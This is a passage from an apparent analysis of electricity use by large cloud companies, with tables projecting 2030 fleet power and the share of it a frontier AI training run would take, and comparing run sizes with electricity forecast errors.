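| Google | 131 | 14.9 GW | 6.6% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 111 | 12.7 GW | 7.8% | 31% |
| Amazon (inferred) | 270 | 30.8 GW | 3.2% | 13% |
| Meta | 75 | 8.5 GW | 11.6% | 46% |

A 16 GW run would need more power than Google's, Microsoft's or Meta's entire fleet uses on average. Only Amazon could host it alone, and the run would take more than half of Amazon's average power. To reach the upper end of the forecast, either these fleets would have to grow faster than 25% a year, or a developer would have to spread the run over several companies' sites.

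Faster growth is possible. Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI data center capacity plausible worldwide by 2030. At three-quarters of capacity, 100 GW of data centers would draw an average of 75 GW. The four fleets in the table would average 67 GW, including search, video, ordinary cloud computing and offices. Both figures could be right, because other companies will own some of the AI capacity, but the comparison suggests that tripling is not an extreme assumption.

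### If either rate slows

Data center fleets could grow much more slowly than they do now. S&P Global reports a forecast that Google's data center capacity will grow by more than 55% between 2026 and 2030. If Google uses 60 TWh in 2026 and its electricity use grows by 55% over those four years, it will use about 93 TWh in 2030, compared with 210 TWh if its use keeps growing by 37% a year.

Growth in run power could also slow, for example because developers find ever-larger clusters too expensive. If run power grew only 1.5-fold a year from 150 MW in 2025, the largest run in 2030 would draw 1.1 GW. The table shows the share of Google's electricity that a 90-day run would use in each case. A dash means the run would need more than the fleet's average power.

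| Google's total in 2030 | 1.1 GW run | 4 GW run | 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 TWh (slower fleet growth) | 2.7% | 9.3% | – |
| 131 TWh (tripling) | 1.9% | 6.6% | – |
| 210 TWh (37% a year) | 1.2% | 4.1% | 16% |

Every case gives a larger share than the 0.74% for 2025. Slower fleet growth raises the share, and slower growth in run power lowers it. If Google's electricity use grows by 37% a year, the share in 2030 will be above 0.74% unless the largest run draws no more than about 720 MW. Some single sites already have more capacity than that, so the share seems likely to rise even if growth in run power slows considerably.

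Forecast errors will probably grow with the fleets, so a run that takes a larger share of a company's electricity could still be hard to notice at some companies. If total electricity use triples by 2030 and the errors stay at their 2025 percentages, the errors will be about 14 TWh at Google, 4.4 TWh at Microsoft and 4.6 TWh at Meta. A 4 GW run lasting 90 days uses 8.6 TWh, nearly twice the error at Microsoft or Meta but well below Google's.

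Most companies that train frontier models do so repeatedly, however. If a company trains one model a year and each run draws 2.2 times the power of the last, a 4 GW run follows a 1.8 GW run. The new run then raises the company's total electricity use by only 4.7 TWh over the year before, which barely exceeds the expected errors at Microsoft and Meta. The forecast would already include part of that increase.
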